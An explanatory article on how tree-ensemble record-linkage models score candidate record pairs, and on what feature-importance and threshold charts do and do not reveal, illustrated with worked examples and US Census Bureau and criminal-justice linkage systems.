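# Explaining tree-ensemble matching models: what feature importance and threshold charts reveal

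## How does a tree ensemble decide whether two records match?

Record linkage is the task of finding which records, in one database or several, describe the same person, company or other entity when no shared identification number links them. Researchers also call it entity resolution, or deduplication when all the records are in one file. A labour economist might need it to connect survey respondents with their employers, and a justice department might need it to tell whether a 2009 booking record and a 2014 prison record describe the same man. Many organisations use a matching model, which is a classifier that takes a pair of records and returns a score for whether they refer to the same entity.

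Many matching models are tree ensembles, which combine many decision trees. A decision tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions that anyone can trace by hand. Nobody can usefully trace several dozen trees at once, so developers tend to supply two charts instead. A feature-importance chart ranks the model's inputs by how much the model relies on them, under one of several definitions of reliance. A threshold chart plots the model's errors at different cut-offs for declaring a match. The people who read these charts are often operators, meaning people who act on the model's links or review them without training in machine learning. How much they can learn from the charts depends on what the model computes, which is easiest to see by following one pair of records through the whole process.

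### From two files to a candidate pair

Suppose one file holds an Ana Martinez, born 14 March 1986, and another holds an Ana Martines with the same date of birth. A model scores this pair only if it passes blocking, which limits comparisons to records that share some value, such as a postcode. Blocking is needed because scoring every possible pair is impractical for large files. Cuffe and Goldschlag (2018) calculated in *Squeezing More Out of Your Data* that, without blocking, matching 100,000 business records against a national register of 6.5 million would require 650 billion comparisons.

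A typical block for people requires the same date of birth and the same Soundex code for the surname. Soundex keeps the first letter of a name and turns the consonants after it into digits according to their sound, so Martinez and Martines both become M635. The two Anas therefore form a candidate pair, which means they have passed the first filters and go on to the model. If two records of the same person share no block, the model never scores them.

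The model's inputs are comparison features rather than raw names and dates. Each feature is a number that describes how well two records agree on one field. Some are yes-or-no values, such as whether the dates of birth are identical. Others are scores, usually between 0 and 1, for how similar two text strings are.

A common one is the Jaro-Winkler similarity. It starts from m, the number of characters that two strings have in common, counting a character only if it sits at roughly the same place in both. Let t be half the number of common characters that appear in a different order. For strings of length a and b, the Jaro part is

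J = (m/a + m/b + (m − t)/m) / 3

and Winkler's modification adds a bonus for a shared beginning:

JW = J + 0.1 × l × (1 − J)

where l is the number of identical opening characters, up to four. MARTINEZ and MARTINES have seven of their eight characters in common, all in order. That gives J = (7/8 + 7/8 + 1)/3 = 0.917 and, with l = 4, JW = 0.95. (Cuffe and Goldschlag print the constant as 0.01, but the scores in their own examples only come out with 0.1.)

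A q-gram similarity cuts both strings into overlapping pieces of q characters and divides the number of shared pieces by the average number of pieces per string. With q = 2, each surname has seven pieces and the two share six, so the score is 0.86. A wrong letter in the middle would change two pieces instead of one and lower the score to 0.71.

Such measures can give very different scores to the same two strings. In Cuffe and Goldschlag's comparison of made-up business addresses, "13 ELM" and "31 MEL" score 0.88 on Jaro-Winkler, 0.25 on two-character q-grams, and a perfect 1 on a cosine measure that counts characters and ignores their order. This is the usual argument for giving a model several measures per field and training it to combine them.

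### How one tree splits

A decision tree learns from candidate pairs already known to be matches or non-matches. At each node, the training program tries the available features and, for a numeric feature, the possible split points, which are the values at which the node can divide the data. It keeps the split that makes the two resulting groups purest. A common measure is Gini impurity, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of true matches in a group. It is 0 for a group of only matches or only non-matches and peaks at 0.5 for an even mix. The program repeats the search inside each group until it reaches a stopping rule, such as a maximum depth. The final groups are called leaves, and a leaf's score is the share of its training pairs that are true matches.

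Here is an example tree with invented counts. It has 1,000 candidate pairs, of which 100 are true matches. Feature D records whether the two dates of birth match exactly. Feature N is name similarity, which counts as high at 0.85 or above.

| Same date of birth (D) | Name similarity (N) | Pairs | True matches | Leaf score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | high | 90 | 86 | 0.956 |
| yes | low | 30 | 4 | 0.133 |
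| no | high | 500 | 8 | 0.011 |
| no | low | 380 | 2 | 0.011 |

The impurity of all 1,000 pairs together is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. Splitting on D lowers the weighted average impurity of the two new groups to 0.065, while splitting on N lowers it only to 0.170, so the tree splits on D first. It then splits the 120 pairs with the same date of birth on N, because 86 of the 90 pairs with similar names match, compared with 4 of the other 30. Splitting the remaining 880 pairs on N would hardly help, because matches are rare whether or not the names are alike, so the tree keeps them in a single leaf with a score of 10/880.

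The pair of Anas has D = yes and N = 0.95, so its score is 0.956. If a clerk had mistyped the date of birth in one of the two records, the pair would have scored 0.011 however similar the names were. The split point of 0.85 applies to one feature at one node of the tree, while the match threshold applies to the final score. The two are easy to confuse because both are numbers between 0 and 1.

### How many trees become one score

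Training a single tree on a different sample of pairs can produce a rather different tree. A random forest, a method Leo Breiman published in 2001, reduces this instability by growing many trees and combining their outputs. Each tree is grown on a random draw of the training pairs and can use only a random subset of the features at each split.

Descriptions of that last step vary. Cuffe and Goldschlag describe a majority vote among the trees. *Modernizing Person-Level Entity Resolution with Biometrically Linked Records* (Gross and Mueller-Smith, 2020), which uses a forest to link criminal justice records, in effect describes the same procedure. However, scikit-learn, the Python library Cuffe and Goldschlag use, averages the trees' leaf scores, which can give a different answer. If three trees score a pair at 0.956, 0.40 and 0.40, two vote against a match, but the average is 0.585, which is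 above a cut-off of 0.5. In a threshold chart of a scikit-learn forest, the cut-off applies to this average.

Gradient boosting grows its trees in sequence, and each new tree corrects the error left by the earlier ones. The corrections are added on the log-odds scale. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 at p = 0.5 and has no limit in either direction, so the corrections can sum to any value while the probability stays between 0 and 1.

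Before the first tree, each of the same 1,000 pairs has the base rate of 0.1, or −2.20 in log-odds. If the first tree has the same three leaves as the example tree, its top leaf holds 90 pairs. The base rate implies 9 matches among them, but there are 86, a shortfall of 77. The usual formula divides this shortfall by the sum of p(1 − p) over the pairs in the leaf, here 90 × 0.09 = 8.1, which gives a correction of 9.5. The program applies only a fraction of the correction, called the learning rate. With a learning rate of one tenth, the log-odds of the pair of Anas rise to −2.20 + 0.95 = −1.25, a probability of 0.22. The next tree starts from there. If every tree had the same leaves, the score would gradually rise to 0.956 over some dozens of rounds. Real boosted models use different splits in each round, so no single tree in the sequence has much meaning alone.

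Anyone who links records can use boosted trees. IPUMS's *Models* page lists random forests and three versions of gradient boosting among the options in hlink, the census-data project's linking software. In slides for a 2024 Census Bureau conference, Sun Kyoung Lee of the University of Michigan named the genealogy company Ancestry as a user of XGBoost, a popular boosting program. But IPUMS itself uses logistic regression for its published links between historical censuses, according to its *MLP Linking Method*.

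Either kind of ensemble produces a match score for each pair before applying any threshold. Strictly, this score summarises the training pairs, although it looks like a probability and often behaves like one. The score of 0.956 means that 86 of 90 training pairs of this kind were matches. How well the score applies to new pairs depends on whether their mix is similar to that of the training pairs.

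### Thresholds and clerical review

The match threshold is the score at or above which the system declares a match. At a threshold of 0.5, the example tree declares 90 matches, and 86 of them are true. Precision, the share of declared matches that are true, is 86/90 = 0.956. Recall, the share of true matches that the system declares, is 86/100 = 0.86, because the other 14 true matches are in the two leaves that score below 0.5.

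A single threshold forces a decision on every pair, even when the evidence is weak. The standard alternative, from Fellegi and Sunter's *Theory for Record Linkage* (1969), uses two thresholds and three outcomes: link, non-link and possible link. The rule divides how often each pattern of agreement occurs among true matches by how often it occurs among non-matches. Pairs with a ratio above the upper threshold become links, and those below the lower threshold become non-links. The user sets tolerable rates of false links and false non-links, and within those limits the rule leaves as few pairs as possible for clerical review, in which people inspect the records and decide.

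The rule is much older than random forests, but it also applies to them. In the example, the pattern "same date of birth, high name similarity" occurs in 86 of 100 matches and in 4 of 900 non-matches, a ratio of about 194. Multiplying this ratio by the odds of a match before any comparison, 1 to 9, gives odds of 21.5 to 1, or a probability of 0.956, which is the leaf score again. So a cut-off on the ratio is also a cut-off on the score. The traditional method and trees estimate the ratio differently. The traditional method assumes that, among matches, agreement on one field is independent of agreement on another, and likewise among non-matches. *Finding Needles in Haystacks* (Abowd, Abramowitz and colleagues, 2024) calls this assumption strong and sometimes untenable. Trees don't need it, because a lower split can depend on the answer to a higher one.

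With thresholds of 0.1 and 0.9, a system built on the example tree would link 90 pairs, reject 880 and send 30 to reviewers. If the reviewers made no mistakes, they would find the 4 matches among the 30 and raise recall to 0.90. The system would still miss the 10 true matches with differing dates of birth.

Reviewers make mistakes, and Abowd and colleagues report the criticism that the error rates of manual review are unknown and its standards may vary between reviewers. In their own project, pairs of reviewers agreed on 93 to 97 percent of cases, depending on the dataset, but reviewers who agree can both be wrong.

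Unusually, Gross and Mueller-Smith could check hand labels against fingerprints. They had research assistants label 5,000 pairs by hand, then trained one forest on those labels and another on the same pairs with labels from fingerprints. Their March 2022 slides report a recall of 0.77 and a precision of 0.95 with the human labels, compared with 0.84 and 0.91 with the fingerprint labels. The assistants had been too cautious about declaring matches, and had given too much weight to names and too little to dates of birth. A forest trained on labels like these will reproduce the same tendencies, and its charts will correctly show them as properties of the model.

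Systems often apply another rule after the threshold. hlink can require a record's best candidate to score some multiple of the second best, so it can reject a high-scoring link if the second-best score is too close. Gross and Mueller-Smith's system instead adds links. If record A matches B, and B matches C, it links A and C whatever that pair's score.

### Two documented systems

Few organisations publish how their matching models work. Two US projects have done so in some detail, and they got their training data in almost opposite ways.

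John Cuffe and Nathan Goldschlag wrote MAMBA (Multiple Algorithm Matching for Better Analytics) at the US Census Bureau to link outside lists of businesses to the Bureau's register of employers. MAMBA searches for matches in a series of blocks, starting with employer identification number and five-digit postcode, then widening to whole states and finally the entire register. Only unmatched records move on to the next block. Within each block, a filter on three-character q-grams of the business name removes 99.5 percent of the possible pairs. For the remaining pairs, MAMBA computes 13 string comparators on the name and the same 13 on the address, giving 26 features, many of them near-duplicates. A forest of 32 trees, each at most 10 levels deep, turns these features into a score. The default threshold is 0.5, and if several register entries pass it, MAMBA puts the highest-scoring one in its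 file of best matches.

The forest learned from about 1,900 hand-reviewed pairs of records. Cuffe and Goldschlag included many high-scoring pairs because true matches are rare in a random draw and the model needs examples of them. The mix of pairs in training therefore differs from the mix in use, so a MAMBA score of 0.6 does not necessarily mean a 60 percent chance that two records match.

Their results support this caution to some extent. In cross-validation, where the program repeatedly sets aside part of the training pairs for testing, precision was over 0.95. Cuffe and Goldschlag then hand-coded 700 further pairs to compare MAMBA with SAS DQ, a commercial matching tool that the Bureau often used. The shares they report imply precision of about 0.80 and recall of 0.97 for MAMBA, against 0.88 and 0.39 for SAS DQ. MAMBA found far more of the true matches but also made more false ones. Its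 precision fell from over 0.95 to about 0.80 between the two tests because precision depends on the pairs tested as well as the model.

Gross and Mueller-Smith avoided hand-labelling almost entirely. Their records cover criminal defendants in Harris County, Texas, and inmates of the Texas state prisons, and contain about 2.8 million distinct combinations of name and date of birth. Both sources include an identifier based on fingerprints and keep the misspellings, aliases and typing errors in the names as clerks first entered them. The data are close to ideal for training because the fingerprint identifiers show which records belong to the same person, while the names contain the kinds of errors the model must learn to handle.

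In a later draft, from May 2021, Gross and Mueller-Smith describe ten overlapping blocks that cut some 2 trillion possible pairs to 17.6 million while keeping 95.2 percent of the true matches. For each remaining pair, they compute 46 comparison features. These include exact agreement on parts of the name and date, Jaro-Winkler and edit distances, agreement after converting nicknames (Mike to Michael), and measures that give more weight to a shared rare name than to a shared common one, such as Smith. Eight further features cover sex and race or ethnicity, so that a tree can, for example, rely less on surnames when both records belong to women, who change surnames more often. They train the forest on one million pairs and set its threshold at 0.42, the value that best balanced precision and recall in training.

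In the 2022 slides, the forest has a precision of 0.93 and a recall of 0.89 on pairs outside the training set. A rule that requires exact agreement on five of six name and date fields has the same precision but a recall of only 0.76, so the forest's advantage is nearly all in the additional matches it finds. The forest did almost as well on Washington State's voter records from 2008 and 2012, a population with many more women, with a precision of 0.92 and a recall of 0.88. The amount of training data seems to matter a great deal, since recall did not stabilize until the training set reached around 250,000 pairs, more than a hundred times what MAMBA had.

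The Criminal Justice Administrative Records System (CJARS), a joint project of the University of Michigan and the Census Bureau, regularly uses the fingerprint-trained forest to decide which records from hundreds of jurisdictions belong to the same person (CJARS, 2023). By 2022 the system covered 37 million people in 30 states, according to *The Criminal Justice Administrative Records System* (Finlay, Mueller-Smith and Papp, 2022). A separate Census Bureau program then connects those people to survey and administrative data on jobs, benefits and families, so an error in the first linkage can carry over into the combined data.

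It is less clear whether the U.S. Census Bureau still uses MAMBA. The Bureau's *Record Linkage & Machine Learning* page, revised in July 2025, describes BigMatch, an in-house program that uses Fellegi-Sunter weights, and does not mention MAMBA. The page covers only the work of the Bureau's statistical research center, so economists elsewhere in the Bureau may still run MAMBA.

### Three questions about one link

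An operator looking at the link between the two Anas might want to know what the model used, whether the link is right, or what would change the decision. These questions are easy to confuse, but an answer to one is often a poor answer to the others.

A local explanation describes how the model scored one pair. For this pair, the example tree used the date of birth and then the name. A global explanation describes the model over many pairs, as importance charts usually do. The two differ even for this small tree. A global chart would list both D and N, but the tree does not use N for 880 of the 1,000 pairs. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the model computes, even if the model is wrong.

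The link is right only if both records belong to the same Ana. Of the 90 training pairs in her leaf, 86 are true matches, and 4 pair records of different people who share a birthday and have similar names. All 90 get the same score and the same faithful explanation. Telling the 4 from the 86 takes evidence that the features do not contain, such as an old address, a phone call or a fingerprint.

An explanation of what would change the decision also describes the model, but it concerns inputs the model did not receive. A name similarity below 0.85 would lower the score to 0.133, and a different date of birth would lower it to 0.011. Either change would undo the link at a threshold of 0.5. A manager could also undo the link by raising the threshold to 0.96, without changing either record.

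## What do the built-in importance scores count?

Most feature-importance charts use figures that the training program already calculates when it chooses splits. For each feature, the program can add up the improvement from every split that uses it, with almost no extra computation. These totals have several names, and the same name can mean different things in different libraries.

### Impurity decrease

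The usual built-in score for random forests is the mean decrease in impurity (MDI), also known as Gini importance. MDI takes the drop in average impurity at each split, weights it by the share of training pairs that reach the node, and credits it to the feature that the split uses. scikit-learn uses this formula for a node that holds n of the N training pairs:

decrease = (n/N) × (G − (n_L/n) × G_L − (n_R/n) × G_R)

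G is the Gini impurity of the node, and L and R mark the groups to its left and right. The program adds the decreases for each feature within a tree and then averages over the trees, as scikit-learn's *Feature importances with a forest of trees* describes. It also rescales the results to sum to 1.

In the example tree, all 1,000 pairs reach the first split, on date of birth (D). Its decrease is 0.18 − 0.12 × 0.375 − 0.88 × 0.0225 = 0.1152. Only 120 pairs reach the split on name similarity (N), so its decrease is 0.12 × (0.375 − 0.75 × 0.085 − 0.25 × 0.231) = 0.0304. Dividing both by their sum gives 0.79 for D and 0.21 for N.

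Much of D's lead comes from its position in the tree. The split on N removes 68 percent of the impurity in its own node, slightly more than the 64 percent that D removes in the root node. N scores lower because few pairs reach its node.

### What the two bars leave out

The importance score of 0.79 for date of birth doesn't show whether a matching date raises or lowers the match score. An operator who sees the long bar will probably assume that it raises the score, which is true in this tree. But Gini impurity is the same whether the share of matches in a group is p or 1 − p, so swapping the match and non-match labels in the training data would not change the bars. This matters more for features with no obvious direction, such as the sex and race features in Gross and Mueller-Smith's forest.

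The scores are totals over all 1,000 pairs, so they also don't describe any particular pair. The Anas and a pair with different dates of birth get the same chart.

The importance scores also don't depend on the match threshold. At a threshold of 0.1, both leaves with the same date of birth pass, with scores of 0.956 and 0.133, so the date of birth alone decides every link. At 0.5, name similarity (N) separates the 90 pairs that the system links from the 30 that it doesn't. The importance of N is 0.21 in both cases, although at the lower threshold the system could ignore names without changing any decision.

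Rescaling also removes information about how good the model is, since the scores of even a nearly useless forest sum to 1. Scikit-learn's *Permutation Importance vs Random Forest Feature Importance (MDI)* advises checking a model's accuracy before looking at its important features, because ranking the inputs of a model that doesn't predict anything has little point.

### Gain, split count and cover

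Boosting libraries offer a wider choice of importance scores. Gain, the counterpart of impurity decrease, measures how much a split lowers the training loss, the error that boosting tries to reduce. Split count is the number of splits that use a feature. Cover measures how many training pairs pass through those splits. XGBoost weights each pair by p(1 − p) when it computes cover, where p is the pair's current score, so pairs already close to 0 or 1 count for little.

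The scores below are for the example tree, treated as the first tree of a boosted model, with each type of score rescaled to sum to 1. The gain calculation omits the penalties XGBoost adds to discourage complex trees.

| Score | Date of birth (D) | Name similarity (N) |
|---|---|---|
| Impurity decrease | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Gain | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Split count | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cover | 0.89 | 0.11 |

In the first round, gain matches impurity decrease because every pair starts from the same base rate. The two differ in later rounds because gain then measures how much a split reduces the error left by the earlier trees.

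The defaults are inconsistent, even within one library. scikit-learn's forests report MDI. According to XGBoost's *Python API Reference*, the plotting function and the function that returns raw scores both default to split count (called "weight"). The current reference lists five possible settings for XGBoost's scikit-learn-style attribute, `feature_importances_`, but doesn't name a default, while an older copy of the documentation on OpenML gives gain. A developer who draws one chart with the plotting function and another from the attribute may therefore get two different feature rankings for the same model. XGBoost's R version avoids some of this confusion by listing gain, cover and frequency (split count as a percentage) side by side.

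LightGBM, another boosting library, plots split count unless the model has a different setting. The code change that introduced this setting, *Configure choice of feature_importance_ in sklearn API*, also made split count its default.

Even the word "gain" has two meanings. In LightGBM it is the total over all splits on a feature. In XGBoost it is the average per split, and the total is called "total_gain". The difference can be large. Suppose the example tree split the pairs with the same date of birth twice more on name similarity, at 0.92 and 0.97, and each split lowered the impurity by another 0.001. If we use impurity decrease in place of gain, name similarity's total would rise from 0.0304 to 0.0324, but its average would fall to 0.0108. Date of birth would lead by 3.6 to 1 on total gain and by almost 11 to 1 on average gain. On split count, name similarity would lead by 3 to 1.

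An operator can't tell which of these numbers a standard plot shows, because both libraries title the chart "Feature importance" by default, and XGBoost labels the axis "Importance score". XGBoost charts omit any feature that no tree uses, so a missing bar means that the model doesn't use that feature, unless the developer has limited the chart to the top few features.

### Agreement flags and continuous similarities

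A yes-or-no flag, such as exact agreement on date of birth, has only one possible split point. A Jaro-Winkler similarity can take hundreds of values in a training set, and the program can try a split between any two neighbouring values. The more splits it tries, the more likely it is to find one that looks good by chance.

If a useless flag has a 5 percent chance of looking informative at some node, a useless feature with ten independent split points has a chance of 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent. Neighbouring split points are not independent, because they divide the pairs in nearly the same way, so the real advantage is smaller, but it always goes to the feature with more split points.

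Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007), in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, measured the effect by simulation. They generated datasets of 120 observations with a yes-or-no outcome and five predictors. One predictor was continuous, and the others were categorical, with 2, 4, 10 and 20 possible values. In the first experiment, no predictor was related to the outcome, so a sound measure should have rated all five equally. Over 1,000 runs, Gini importance strongly favoured the continuous predictor and those with many categories. Split count showed a milder version of the same bias.

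In the second experiment, only the two-valued predictor affected the outcome. At the strongest setting, the chance of a positive outcome was 30 percent for one of its values and 70 percent for the other. Despite this large effect, Gini importance failed to identify the predictor as important. The predictor's average score was only slightly higher than when it had been pure noise.

Strobl and colleagues traced the bias to two causes. One is the number of possible splits, which grows exponentially with the number of unordered categories. Two categories allow one split, and four allow seven. The other is the random draw of training data for each tree. Forests usually draw with replacement, so some observations appear two or three times and others not at all. This exaggerates small chance patterns in the data, especially for predictors with many categories.

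The bias affected predictions as well as charts. At the strongest setting, the standard forest misclassified 40 percent of new cases, compared with 34 percent for a forest designed to avoid both causes. Given how the data were generated, no method could achieve an error rate below 30 percent.

These results are relevant to matching because the informative predictor had two values, like an agreement flag, and one of the uninformative predictors was continuous, like a similarity score. The size of the effect may not carry over. Samples of 120 are tiny for record linkage, and chance has almost no influence on the first few splits of a tree trained on a million pairs. Similarity scores also often should rank higher in importance than flags because they contain more information. But if trees grow to full depth, their lower nodes hold only a few pairs however large the training set is, so chance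 can still affect the splits there.

Flags have a further disadvantage in matching, especially when importance is measured by split count. A flag can split the data only once on any path from the root to a leaf, because all the pairs below the split have the same value. A similarity can split it at every level, so in a tree ten levels deep, the maximum in the Census Bureau's MAMBA, a single path could contain ten splits on one name similarity but at most one on a given flag.

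So if name similarity ranks slightly above an exact match on date of birth in an MDI or split-count chart, this is weak evidence that names are the better guide. Human labels make the chart even harder to interpret. A forest trained on the labels of Gross and Mueller-Smith's research assistants would actually rely too much on names, but split-point bias could also raise name similarity's score, and MDI alone can't separate the two effects.

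### Why training data can reward noise

The program normally computes built-in scores on the same pairs it used to grow the trees. A split can never raise the average impurity on those pairs, so every split on a feature adds to its score or leaves it unchanged. A feature with no predictive value therefore accumulates small increases in its score.

Suppose each of the 1,000 pairs in the example also has a random number, R, different for every pair. After the splits on D and N, 0.0344 of the original impurity of 0.18 remains in the three leaves. If the program keeps splitting on R until every leaf is pure, R gets credit for removing all of it. The rescaled scores become 0.64 for D, 0.19 for R and 0.17 for N, so the random number ranks above name similarity.

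The scikit-learn developers show the same effect on real data. They add two random columns to data on *Titanic* passengers, one with a different number for each passenger and one with only three possible values, then train a forest to predict who survived. The forest correctly classifies every passenger in the training set and about 81 percent of the others. MDI ranks the column of different numbers among the most important features, well above the column with three values. When the developers instead shuffle each column in held-out data and measure the loss of accuracy, a method the next section explains, both random columns score close to zero.

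The bar for R is accurate in the sense that the trees do split on R, and the score of a new pair would depend on its random number. But it is not evidence that R helps to identify matches, because this kind of chart shows what the program did with the training pairs, including its mistakes.

A depth limit or a minimum leaf size reduces the opportunity for such splits. The example tree has little chance to use R because it stops with 30 pairs in its smallest leaf. MAMBA's depth limit of ten levels also helps, but it still allows up to 1,024 leaves for about 1,900 training pairs.

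### Corrections since 2007

Strobl and colleagues proposed changing how the forest is built. Their version first chooses the feature for each split with a statistical test that accounts for the number of categories, then looks for the split point. Each tree learns from 63.2 percent of the data, drawn without replacement. In their simulations, these changes removed the bias in split count, but they don't help explain a standard forest already in use.

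Other researchers have kept the standard approach and corrected the score. In *The revival of the Gini importance?*, Nembrini, König and Wright (2018) let the trees also split on shuffled copies of the features. A shuffled copy has the same values as the original but no connection to the outcome, so its score estimates how much importance the original would get by chance. The method subtracts this from the original's score. They report that the corrected score no longer depends on the number of categories and takes hardly longer to compute than ordinary MDI. They also correct a bias against genetic variants that are rare in the data. A similar bias may affect agreement flags that are nearly always "no" among candidate pairs.

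A different correction uses data that a tree has not learned from. When a forest draws its training data with replacement, each tree leaves out about a third of the pairs. Wright, Burk and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning in Epidemiology*, explain that these "out-of-bag" cases can be used to test a forest without setting any data aside. Zhou and Hooker, in *Unbiased Measurement of Feature Importance in Tree-Based Methods*, use unseen data to measure the improvement from each split, which corrects the bias towards features with many split points. For the random number R, the improvement would average about zero, because its splits separate new matches from new non-matches no better than chance. Loecher (2020), in *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees*, identified what several out-of-bag corrections have in common, and showed that training data can also bias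 SHAP values, which score features for each pair and are covered in a later section.

MDI+ is a more general reworking of MDI. A feature's MDI in one tree is equivalent to a measure of fit from a linear regression whose inputs are the tree's splits on that feature. *Integrating Random Forests and Generalized Linear Models for Improved Accuracy and Interpretability* (2023) uses this equivalence to replace that regression with better ones. For a yes-or-no outcome such as match or non-match, an analyst can use a logistic model instead, and can add a penalty that discourages overfitting.

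In a message to scikit-learn's mailing list titled *Breiman vs. scikit-learn definition of Feature Importance*, Louppe (2018) pointed out that MDI is provably unbiased if the program picks each split at random and stops before it starts to split on noise. On this view, the bias comes from the search for the best split, not from MDI itself. But ordinary forests and boosted trees search for the best split, so the proof doesn't cover most matching models.

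The corrections have been slow to reach the default charts. *Unity Forests* (2026) says MDI was popular "for a long time" and calls shuffling probably the most widely used alternative. Yet the ensemble changes in scikit-learn's *Version 1.9* (2026), released in June, include no debiased score. They do fix wrongly scaled impurity values that sometimes led to unexpected trees in two of the library's gradient-boosting classes.

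A corrected score estimates how much a feature helps with new pairs, while plain MDI records how much the feature reduced impurity in training. Plain MDI is therefore still useful for understanding what an overfitted forest computes, because it counts the splits on noise.

### When the effect rises and the score falls

Even with unlimited data and no noise, gain can rank features strangely. *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) demonstrates this with two tiny trees, and *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) develops the demonstration further. Both trees predict a risk score from two symptoms, fever and cough. Each of the four combinations of symptoms makes up a quarter of the data, and the predictions are exactly right.

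| Fever | Cough | Output of tree A | Output of tree B |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 | 0 |
| yes | no | 0 | 0 |
| no | yes | 0 | 10 |
| yes | yes | 80 | 90 |

Tree B is tree A with an extra 10 points for anyone who has a cough, so cough has a larger effect in B. Cough adds 0 or 80 points in tree A, depending on fever, and 10 or 90 in tree B.

Tree A splits on fever first. That split lowers the mean squared error from 1,200 to 800, and the splits on cough then lower it to 0, so fever has a gain of 400 and cough has a gain of 800. Cough has a larger effect in tree B, so tree B splits on it first. That split lowers the error from 1,425 to 800, and the splits on fever then lower it to 0, so cough has a gain of 625 and fever has a gain of 800. Cough's gain is lower in tree B and ranks second instead of first, even though its effect is larger. Its split count also falls from 2 to 1, because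 tree B splits on cough once at the top, while tree A splits on it twice below fever.

Lundberg and colleagues call a measure with this defect inconsistent. The defect arises because most of the risk depends on the combination of symptoms. The first split can't separate people with both symptoms from those with only one, so the lower split gets most of the credit for the combination. When cough moves to the top, that credit goes to fever.

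The trees are artificial, and they don't show how often real rankings go wrong in this way. But the example tree has much the same structure, since a match usually requires both the same date of birth and similar names. Suppose it also split the 880 pairs with different dates of birth on name similarity, which would give it four leaves, one for each combination of D and N. Another tree could reach the same four leaves by splitting on names first and dates second. The two trees would give every pair an identical score, but their importance scores would differ:

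| Order of splits | Date of birth (D) | Name similarity (N) |
|---|---|---|
| D first, then N | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| N first, then D | 0.93 | 0.07 |

Name similarity loses two-thirds of its score by moving to the top, although nothing about the model's output has changed.

If every feature were available at each split, a tree would always start with D here, but a random forest considers only some of the features at each split. Some of its trees would have to start with N, and the chart would average over both orders. Boosted trees often consider every feature at every split, so they have less of this accidental averaging. As a remedy, Lundberg and colleagues propose SHAP values, which are designed to average over all possible orders.

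## What does shuffling a feature measure?

Permutation importance measures how much worse a trained model performs when one of its inputs is scrambled. Breiman devised it for random forests, and later researchers extended it to any model, as Wright and colleagues describe. It needs labelled pairs and a performance metric, but no access to the inside of the model. The procedure in scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance* has five steps:

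1. Score the pairs with the trained model and compute the metric.
2. Shuffle one feature's column, so that each pair gets another pair's value. Leave the other columns and the labels alone.
3. Score the pairs again with the same model and recompute the metric.
4. Subtract the new result from the old one. The loss is the feature's importance.
5. Repeat with fresh shuffles, average the losses, and go on to the next feature.

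The pairs should be held out from training, because shuffling a feature that the trees have merely memorised, such as the random number R from the previous section, could cause a large loss on the training pairs.

### Shuffling the example tree

Suppose the 1,000 pairs in the example are held out and the match threshold is 0.5. The metric is F1, which combines precision and recall. It equals twice the number of correct matches, divided by the sum of declared matches and true matches. The tree declares 90 matches, of which 86 are correct, and there are 100 true matches, so F1 is 172/190 = 0.905.

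Shuffling date of birth (D) reassigns the 120 "yes" values at random, so each pair has a 12 percent chance of getting one. The tree now links 12 percent of the 590 pairs with similar names, or 70.8 pairs on average. Only 94 of the 590 are true matches, so about 11.3 of the links are correct. F1 falls to 22.6/170.8 = 0.13.

Shuffling name similarity (N) gives each pair a 59 percent chance of a high value. The tree then links 59 percent of the 120 pairs with the same date of birth, again 70.8 pairs. But 90 of those 120 are true matches, so about 53.1 links are correct, and F1 falls only to 0.62. The importance scores are therefore 0.77 for D and 0.28 for N.

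These are averages over many shuffles. The procedure repeats step 2 because a single shuffle of D could easily leave 8 or 14 correct links instead of 11.

Unlike impurity importance, these scores depend on the match threshold. At a threshold of 0.1, date of birth alone determines every link, so the importance of N is zero.

### How the metric changes the chart

The same two shuffles look quite different under other metrics:

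| Metric | Original data | D shuffled | N shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.982 | 0.852 | 0.935 |
| Precision | 0.956 | 0.159 | 0.750 |
| Recall | 0.860 | 0.113 | 0.531 |
| F1 | 0.905 | 0.132 | 0.622 |

Accuracy is the share of all pairs that the model classifies correctly. It can stay high even when the model is bad at finding matches, because 90% of the candidate pairs here are non-matches and a model that never declared a match would have an accuracy of 0.90.

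Looser blocking makes this worse. Suppose it adds 9,000 pairs with different dates and dissimilar names, none of them true matches. The tree still makes the same 90 links. Shuffling either feature now lowers accuracy only from 0.998 to about 0.990, while F1 falls to 0.02 for D and 0.10 for N. The F1 importance of N has risen from 0.28 to 0.81 because most pairs now have dissimilar names, so a shuffle nearly always replaces a true match's high name similarity with a low one. Two charts of one model can differ this much just because the developer drew the test pairs from different blocks.

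scikit-learn warns that the choice of metric can be critical for imbalanced data such as these. Its classifiers use accuracy unless the developer specifies something else, which is a poor default for record matching. The ranking can also change in less extreme cases. In the library's example of a model that predicts the progression of diabetes, a patient's sex clears the bar for importance under two metrics but not under a third.

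Some charts show importance as a ratio instead of a difference, and Wright and colleagues describe both. In the original example, shuffling D raises the error rate from 1.8 to 14.8 percent, so D's importance is 0.13 as a difference and 8.2 as a ratio.

### Pairs that cannot exist

All the shuffled pairs in the example could occur in real files, because people with the same date of birth can have similar or different names. But many matching models have several comparison features for the same field, and those features constrain one another. If two names have a Jaro-Winkler similarity of 1, they are identical, so their edit distance (the number of single-character changes that turn one into the other) must be 0. Shuffling only the edit distances can create an impossible pair, with a similarity of 1 and an edit distance of 7.

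A forest will still score such a pair, because every combination of values leads to some leaf in each tree. Trees that test Jaro-Winkler first will classify it as a match, and trees that test edit distance first will classify it as a non-match. No training pair looked like this, so the forest is extrapolating, and the data gave no basis for favouring one group of trees over the other. The importance score correctly describes how the forest handles the shuffled pairs, but it partly reflects pairs that no operator will ever see.

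The problem occurs wherever developers compute one feature from others. *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (2026) describes it in gamma-ray astronomy, where software calculates the density of a light flash from its size, width and length. Shuffling only the width leaves a density that no longer matches the other three values.

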